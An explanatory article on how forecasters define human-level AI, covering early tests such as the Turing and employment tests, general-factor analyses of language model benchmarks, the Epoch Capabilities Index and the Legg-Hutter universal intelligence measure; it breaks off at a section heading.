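# Defining human-level intelligence for AI forecasts

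## What a forecast needs from a definition of intelligence

Human-level artificial intelligence is a computer system that can match people across the range of mental tasks. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers, companies and governments plan around when such a system might arrive, but experts' estimates differ by decades. Part of the difference comes from the definition. Two people who expect the same machines in the same years can still give different dates because they define human-level intelligence differently.

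The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, so long as they could do tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle. Later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, and Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward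 AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

The book's definition already differed from Gubrud's. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, it required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. A machine that met all of Gubrud's conditions but had no understanding of itself would fail this definition. Goertzel was relaxed about the term's weaknesses. He wrote that no real system is ever totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

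### An event, a date and a way to settle disputes

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2035. For it to be worth much, people who disagree now must be able to agree in 2036 on who was right. Weather forecasts meet this condition easily. If someone gives a 30 per cent chance of at least 10 millimetres of rain at a certain weather station tomorrow, people can settle any disagreement by checking the station's rain gauge.

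The phrase "an AI as intelligent as a human" lacks the details that the rain forecast has. Intelligence has no unit comparable to the millimetre, and the phrase doesn't specify which human, which tasks, what tools, how much time to prepare, or who would judge the result. It doesn't pick out a single date either, because machines overtake people at different tasks in different decades: at arithmetic by the middle of the twentieth century, at chess in the 1990s, and at much household work later still. In 1997, Gubrud thought AI systems would probably develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", in which case there may never be a day when a machine is simply level with a person.

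Forecasters repair it with a handful of tools.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational definition | A definition in terms of the observations that would settle whether something is the case | "Fluent in French" means a pass in a particular advanced examination. |
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for a quantity nobody can measure directly | A teacher uses exam marks to judge how well a pupil understands the subject. |
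| Battery | A set of different tests, given together to cover a range of abilities | A psychologist gives one person a vocabulary test, a memory test and a set of visual puzzles. |
| Human baseline | The measured performance of people on the same tasks, for comparison with a system | Five hundred adults work through the same puzzles as the AI system, under the same instructions. |
| Resolution criteria | The written conditions that decide a forecasting question | The answer is yes if a certain institute publishes a score above the adult median before 2035, and otherwise no. |

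These tools make it easier to agree on whether a forecast came true, but they usually make the forecast less relevant. As the wording gets tighter, the forecast becomes easier to settle but more about performance on a test. Everyone can accept that a machine beat the adult median on a set of puzzles and still disagree about whether that was what they had hoped for or worried about.

### Experts who declined to give a date

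In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers for an *Interview series on risks from AI*. One question asked for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI research society AAAI, replied that he considered the question unanswerable because he did not think the common notion of human-level intelligence was meaningful. Alan Bundy thought the concept was not well formed. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects these replies and a similar one from William Uther.

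In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Uther said the question wrongly assumes that intelligence is a one-dimensional quantity. He pointed out that machines already played better chess than the best humans and drove cars roughly as well as people did, yet no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. He also asked when the comparison should be made. If a robot would become as smart as a 20-year-old after 20 years of human-style training, it could be said to have human-level intelligence either before that training or only after it. A forecaster who doesn't specify which could be off by two decades even if they are right about the technology.

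Uther found a question about automated science much clearer. Kruel asked other researchers a similar question, by what year AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This time Pei Wang answered 2020, 2030 and 2050 for the three probabilities, and J. Storrs Hall answered 2020, 2030 and 2040. Their dates nearly match, but Wang explained that by "roughly as good as humans" he meant a system working on roughly the same principles as the human mind, which need not have the same capabilities. A test score could not settle whether a system met that definition. Paul Cohen gave no years. He pointed out that programs had been making modest scientific discoveries since the 1970s, and he saw little reason to think that people want complete, autonomous machine scientists. The more specific wording made the experts readier to answer, but it didn't ensure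 that they were answering the same question.

In reply to the refusals, Muehlhauser argued that a vague definition can still be useful. Mathematicians used numbers for millennia before anyone defined "number" in the modern sense. His better example is the self-driving car. Engineers had no agreed definition of one, and it was unclear whether a car that follows a buried cable would count, but they still made progress. In 1995 a car called Navlab drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. In 2005 robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course using only the coordinates of the route. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, though they still struggled with snow.

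That argument supports doing research and talking seriously about AGI, but it supports forecasting less well. If two people had bet in 1985 on whether self-driving cars would exist within ten years, Navlab's trip would have left them arguing over the remaining 1.8 per cent, with no way to settle the bet. Muehlhauser partly conceded this. He wrote that a term that carries no information is useless, and that he meant to work towards an operational definition.

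His working definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. It has two parts. "Optimization power" is how well an agent can bring about what it prefers, over a wide range of environments. Efficiency comes in when he divides that power by the resources the agent uses:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

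If two programs plan an airline's schedules equally well, but one needs a laptop for an hour and the other needs a data centre for a week, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Because the definition concerns performance, it applies to insects, people and machines, and treats consciousness as a separate matter. But neither performance nor resource use has a unit. In a footnote, MIRI suggested fixing a standard set of goals and environments, weighted towards the ones people care about, such as doing science. The result would then depend heavily on the weights, which someone has to choose.

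### Four early tests

*What is AGI?*, a second MIRI post from the same year, moved from intelligence to AGI and listed four possible operational definitions, in what Muehlhauser considered increasing order of difficulty. Each uses one kind of achievement as a proxy for human ability as a whole. A system may pass such a test without the general ability that interests the forecaster, or fail it despite having plenty of that ability.

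The oldest is the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether they can pass for a person in conversation. Muehlhauser used the version behind the Loebner Prize, a contest that offered $100,000 to the first winner. Roughly, a program would have to fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and images. The exact rules would be set only after a program had won a smaller prize, so even this seemingly concrete test lacked final resolution criteria.

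A very simple program can seem intelligent in conversation if the judges are easy to please. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's remarks back into questions, persuaded some of its users that it understood them. The result of a Turing test depends heavily on the judges, so the forecasting site Metaculus has written a much stricter version, with expert judges and at least two hours of conversation. A very able system could also fail the test because it answers too quickly, knows too much, or will not pretend to be human. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) records other complaints from critics, who found the test too behavioural, too oriented to language, and not grounded in the physical world.

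The coffee test addresses the last of those complaints. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a criterion in 2012. The robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out the buttons and find the coffee in the cabinet. A robot could pass without being able to follow an argument or learn a new trade, especially if its makers had trained it on thousands of kitchens. A program without a robot body would fail, however good it was at proving theorems.

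The coffee test may also not belong near the easy end of the list. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Cohen thought a narrow area of science would be easier for a machine than the common sense a home-help robot would need.

Goertzel's own suggestion, also from 2012, was the robot college student. He would accept that AGI exists when a robot can enrol at a human university, take classes as human students do, and get its degree. This tests far more than making a cup of coffee does, since the student has to learn new material over several years. Still, a degree mostly certifies the kinds of learning that universities can examine, and a robot with one might be hopeless at running a shop or noticing that a colleague is upset. Failure would be even weaker evidence, because most adults have no degree and nobody concludes that they lack human-level intelligence. A university could also refuse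 to admit the robot, and the forecast would then depend on an admissions decision rather than the robot's abilities.

Muehlhauser leaned towards the last and hardest of the four, the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed in 2005. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints Nilsson's sample of jobs from an American list, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might find this far too difficult was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He later added that AI would only need to be capable of automating the jobs, not actually automate them, since many of today's jobs are likely to disappear anyway.

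A large collection of separate programs, one for each job, could perhaps pass Nilsson's test without general intelligence. Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, and his wording does not require any one of them to do more than a single job. Muehlhauser had described something similar called "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow systems of the day. He denied that it would be generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily be able to transfer what it learned in one field to another. If AGI means one system that can learn anything, the test's wording has to exclude such bundles, though a forecaster interested only in the effect on employment may not care about the difference.

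A definition can just as easily demand more than any human can do. MIRI proposed giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list, but admitted that this was a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass them all. It argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had an entire lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. Physical jobs raise a further difficulty. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. A person could do about eight of the 22 jobs in his sample entirely at a computer, if the marriage counsellor sees couples by video. A program that did those eight perfectly but had no body would score 8/22, or 36 per cent. Nilsson's scale has no threshold below 100 per cent for "human-level", so a forecaster has to pick one.

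A machine might also pass any of the four tests without having general intelligence. People choose such tasks because they cannot imagine doing them without general intelligence, but then an engineer finds a way, as happened with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They cautioned that there might be some trick that did for chess what the wheel does for the leg, and taught nobody anything about human thought. The caution proved more accurate. Machines had been beating the best players for about 15 years when Muehlhauser wrote, and he still thought AGI was several decades away. He saw the same pattern in Google's self-driving cars, which relied on detailed maps that the company had made in advance.

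### The proxies now in use, and the order of decisions

Later definitions have mostly replaced the single feat with three kinds of broader measure. The first is a battery of cognitive tests. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and a broad sample of adults. They would report a cognitive profile, with a separate score for each faculty. The second proxy is work, which Nilsson's successors measure by counting the jobs or tasks that machines can do. The third uses a brain as its reference. A whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's behaviour, would be human-level by construction, without anyone having to define intelligence.

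The right definition depends on what the forecast is for. Burnell and colleagues regard cognitive tests and tests in real deployment as complementary, because cognitive tests help to explain why a system fails and deployment tests help to predict its economic effects. A score on a test of attention is of little use to someone planning for unemployment, and a count of automated jobs may be of little use to someone studying how machines learn.

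Writing a definition therefore involves several choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. It makes sense to ask first whether a single number can describe ability at all, because if human and machine ability both rise and fall as one quantity, a single well-chosen test might be enough, but if Uther was right, no single test can be. The next choice is the proxy, which narrows the choice of people to compare with, since a test of paralegal work, unlike a test of memory, calls for paralegals. The definer then needs a rule for combining the scores, including whether brilliance at one thing can make up for failure at another, and some evidence that tests designed for people measure the same ability in a machine. The last steps are to word the question and name a judge.

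## Whether one number can summarise ability in people and in AI models

The best argument for a single number comes from psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at arithmetic and at picturing a shape from behind. Psychologists measure this link with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 when there is no such link. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

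In people, the correlations between scores on different cognitive tests are overwhelmingly positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Skills could instead have traded off, since hours spent on algebra are hours not spent on reading. The choice of tests also seems to matter little. As Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), general factors from separately built test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, and the general factor, g, strongly predicts job performance, education and health. If AI systems were like this, a forecaster could choose any reasonably broad battery, set a threshold on the total score, and trust it as a guide to abilities the battery left out.

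### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives n tests to a large group of people. She rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. The total variance is then n. She then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between people, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.

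If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are all equal, at 1/√n. The variance of the sum is then

(1/n) × [n + n(n − 1)r] = 1 + (n − 1)r

The n inside the brackets comes from the tests' own variances, and n(n − 1)r comes from the correlations between them. Dividing by the total variance gives the component's share:

share = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If three tests correlate with one another at r = 0.5, one number per person preserves (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or two thirds, of the variation in people's scores. The other third consists of individual strengths and weaknesses, such as being much better at vocabulary than at arithmetic.

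The share also depends on the number of tests. Even if three tests were unrelated, the first component would have a third of the variance, because each test contributes that much. Twelve tests with r = 0.5 give 54 per cent, and the share falls towards 50 as more tests are added. Factor analysis, a closely related method, sets aside the variance peculiar to each test, including measurement error, and would give 50 per cent for the three tests in the example. A percentage therefore means little unless the method and the number of tests are also given.

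### What g measures

Because g comes from correlations, it describes how people differ from one another. In a town of identical people with identical upbringings, everyone would get the same scores, so a psychologist could not extract a general factor, even though each resident could still think. A person's g score is their position relative to the others who took the tests, whereas a heart rate can be measured without reference to anyone else.

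Krakauer separates two ideas that are often both called g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern, which few researchers dispute. Psychological g is a single capacity in the mind or brain that causes the pattern, and its existence is much less certain.

Spearman believed in a common cause, which he called "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, thought it might be the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. If either was right, anything that improved this capacity should improve performance on all the tests.

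Mutualism explains the same correlations without a common cause. On this theory, separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words more quickly, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow explanations, so an early advantage in one ability spreads to the rest. According to process overlap theory, different tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. Someone who is easily distracted will lose marks on both memory and reasoning tests, even if the two abilities are otherwise distinct.

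All three explanations fit a positive manifold, so we can't choose between them on that evidence alone, but they have different implications for AI. If g reflects a common cause in people, engineers might be able to build something equivalent and measure its improvement. If g comes from the way children develop, or from the particular processes that human tests share, an AI system that learned differently might do extremely well on half the tests and very badly on the rest.

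### The levels below g

Even psychologists who accept g seldom think it fully describes someone's abilities. The main framework for describing the rest is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's large survey of earlier factor analyses. The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as reasoning with numbers. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, about 16 in a 2018 version. Carroll put g at the top, but Horn rejected it, so some versions leave it out.

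Ilić and Gignac pick out seven broad abilities as the most studied:

- Fluid reasoning is solving unfamiliar problems.
- Comprehension-knowledge is understanding and communicating what a culture considers worth knowing.
- Short-term memory covers roughly the last minute.
- Visual processing includes tasks such as rotating a shape in the mind.
- Quantitative knowledge is knowledge of mathematics and its procedures.
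- Processing speed is quickness at simple, familiar operations.
- Reading and writing form one ability together.

Two people with the same g can have very different profiles across these abilities, and a psychologist trying to find out why a child struggles at school will usually care more about the profile than about g.

CHC theory has critics within psychology, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Critics complain that the theory explains little, that it has not produced testable predictions, and that its development is too closely tied to one commercial test, the Woodcock-Johnson. The last complaint is worrying because several AI batteries take their categories from the theory. If researchers build a test around a list of abilities and then use the test to confirm the list, the result is weak evidence that the mind is divided that way. Even if the critics are wrong, CHC theory is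 about how people differ and was never meant to list the parts that every intelligent system must have.

### The same analysis on language models

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They analyse each model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, as they would a person's scores on mental tests.

The first studies found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied models mostly from the GPT-3 generation and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of a text. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict text worse (−0.50). This is hard to reconcile with a single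 ability that rises or falls as a whole. With only 29 models for 27 tasks, the three-factor description fitted the data poorly, but the researchers found a similar division when they reran the analysis with a method better suited to small samples.

Ilić and Gignac had far more models and found a much stronger general factor. Their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, against 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They suggested that part of the gap comes from more reliable tests, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Their battery was also narrower than a human one, with no tests of spatial ability. They had expected four broad abilities from CHC theory to appear beneath the general factor, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. For example, they had classed HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, as fluid reasoning,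 but it correlated at only 0.45 with another fluid reasoning test and at 0.95 with a reading test.

The most useful result for forecasters comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component of their benchmark scores explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. They then used such components to predict performance on other tasks. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that require a series of actions. Such a summary does some of what g does in people, because it predicts results on tasks outside the original battery.

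| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between studies over the number of factors to their choice of models and tests. A sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will tend to produce a large general factor, because the strong ones do better on every test. A battery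 of only written questions can't show whether visual ability is separate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to turn this common factor into a working scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It addresses the difficulty of comparing old models with new ones. Benchmarks last only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one often have no useful benchmark in common.

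Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve.

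This method can link two benchmarks through a model that has taken both. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that model B scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 20 per cent on a hard one. Reversing the curve puts B 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard test's, so the tests are 3.6 units apart. If model A has taken only the easy test, model C has taken only the hard test, and both scored 50 per cent, C must be 3.6 units more capable than A.

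Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, by finding the values whose predictions best fit 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

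On this scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), scored 136.6 in September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not use this kind of reasoning.

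The index is good for studying the pace of progress. Epoch AI used it to find that the best score began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, which would be hard to see in a collection of short-lived benchmarks. This finding assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions such assumptions. Scores can put models in the right order without being proportional to ability, and human testing has the same problem. In the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, so the claim that GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5 is better supported than the claim that progress sped up by 90 per cent.

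Ho and colleagues assume that one number captures what a model can do. They write that this "is of course not the case", but defend the assumption for its simplicity. Their predictions worked fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but the errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

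Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the same pattern in a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it have positive weights. The second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agent tasks but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness".

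### Why models' scores rise together

A strong general factor can arise without a general ability. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Language models also improve over time, and Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. That alone would produce positive correlations between tasks.

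One can test this by comparing children of the same age, or models from the same date. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks against release date, then compared only how far each model scored above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. The first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 per cent, which matches what the formula gives for five tests with that correlation. So models that score well for their date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others, and release date explains only a small part of the general factor.

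The correction does not remove differences in resources, since two companies can release models in the same week after spending very different amounts on them. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, each doubling of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) raises the first component by about the same amount. Families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, partly because they learn from different data.

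A general factor among models could therefore be mostly a measure of compute and the quality of training. That would make it very useful for predicting next year's models, since forecasters can project compute, but weaker evidence that models have one general ability comparable to a person's. Model size explains only part of the factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in it.

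Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. The Claudiness component is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this fairly weak evidence and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

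The distinction matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a rise of 15 points on the index is a good reason to expect those abilities to improve too. In the contingent world, they may not improve at all until a developer decides to fund work on them. A new benchmark for an unusual ability could help to show which world we are in, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for a model.

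Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up as developers specialise. In four-benchmark analyses, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that the later group contained only four models, which is too few to establish a second factor. He also reports that, once he removes the general factor, the remaining correlations between five benchmarks are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. But the average would be about −1/4 even with no specialisation, because removing a component with nearly equal weights forces what is left of the five scores to add up to almost zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on at least one other. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They link competition mathematics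 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Where the human level would be

Even if models do have a single general ability, a forecaster would still need to know how much of it a human has, and that can't be worked out from correlations between models' benchmark scores. If every model gained 20 percentage points on every benchmark, all the correlations would stay the same.

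For the same reason, finding a general factor in AI models doesn't show that AGI has arrived. People of every level of ability show a general factor. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to define AGI by the positive manifold rather than by any level of performance. Quite weak models would meet that definition, since the average model in their sample got only 18 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems. The definition is coherent, but it doesn't help forecast when machines will match people.

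The ECI's scale is fixed by two AI models, so it has no human reference point either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a trade-off between ease of interpretation and breadth. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ties its measure to the time people need for a task, which makes the result easier to interpret. The ECI isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks, so it can combine many more of them. If the ECI's top score kept rising by 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 167, it would pass 180 in the second half of 2027. Whether it does so would be a good forecasting question, though not one about human-level AI. The question would also have to fix the version of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new data arrive.

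Calculating an ECI for people from the same benchmarks would not give a reliable comparison with models. Under the formula, with positive slopes, whoever has the higher C should score higher on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty. Models come close enough to this pattern for the index to work, but it fails when people are compared with models. Most adults find the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and can do little more than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For several years, many language models showed the opposite pattern. A person would rank above such a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions, so no single value of C for each can fit both results. William Uther made the same point with his example of chess programs and messy bedrooms.

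The index could still give the person a number between the two results, but that number would depend on how many puzzles and science questions the collection happened to include. Adding more science benchmarks would lower the human score and bring forward the date at which machines "reach human level", even if the machines stayed the same.

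## Formal measures of intelligence for any agent

A person's position on an index of benchmarks depends on which benchmarks it includes. One remedy might be to include every possible task and weight the tasks by a rule that doesn't mention people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter set out to do this with a measure meant to apply equally to humans, flies and chatbots. They had good reason not to borrow tests from psychology. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes how Sanghi and Dowe gave IQ tests to some simple programs in 2003. The programs scored about as well as people but were almost useless for anything else.

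Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of existing definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts on what it observes, and its environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze or a game of chess. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands in for a goal, as food does when a psychologist trains a rat.

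### A sum over every environment

Their formula adds up the agent's success in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, so long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, from 0 to 1.
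- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. For example, an examinee who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 instead of 10 loses the mark, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces those four numbers followed by 58.

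*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments by simplicity also raises a practical concern, because simple environments aren't necessarily important. Running a hospital would count for almost nothing compared with playing a two-button game.

Still, the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. A program that also remembers its previous move does better again, and so does one that plans two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so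 far and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### How a change of reference machine reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program. But the weights are powers of two, so this change can multiply or divide a weight by a large factor.

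Suppose there are only three environments. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward for pressing a different button from last time. In the slide game, it has to give up a small reward to climb a slide and then gets a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. One agent is a general learner and the other is a chess program, with the following invented numbers:

| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | K on machine A | K on machine B |
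|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Slide game | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6 | 2 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.302, and the chess program scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 0.9/64 = 0.052. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so a program that specifies chess is very short. On machine B, the learner scores 0.8/32 + 0.8/64 + 0.1/4 = 0.063, and the chess program scores 0.1/32 + 0.1/64 + 0.9/4 = 0.230. The ranking reverses, although both agents behave as before and no complexity changes by more than four bits.

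Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can be large. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with none, and chose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. Adding ten bits to the program for every other environment is enough to produce these weights, because it divides the weight of each by 2^10, or about a thousand.

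"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on Legg-Hutter intelligence with some choice of reference machine. With other choices, AIXI can score close to the minimum. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Markus Müller tried to exclude such contrived machines by identifying natural ones from how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another option is to allow only machines with short translations to and from an agreed standard, but someone would still have to choose the standard. An arbitrary choice of language therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of benchmarks. This choice is at least visible, since anyone who inspects machine B can see that it favours chess.

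### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. So a researcher can find a short description of an environment but can't always prove that it is the shortest.

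Legg and Hutter therefore presented their measure as a definition, not a test. They suggested approximating the measure by generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Levin's complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and can be computed, could replace K. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the sampling idea into a score called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Sampling avoids computing K, but someone still has to choose the language the programs are written in.

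José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier related measure, uses letter sequences whose complexity he could calculate. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12. Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got reasonable results, so a common scale for people and machines is possible in a narrow area. Their main criticism was that the test taker only has to predict letters, not act. A program written specially for letter sequences might also do well, the same weakness that Sanghi and Dowe exposed in IQ tests.

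### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

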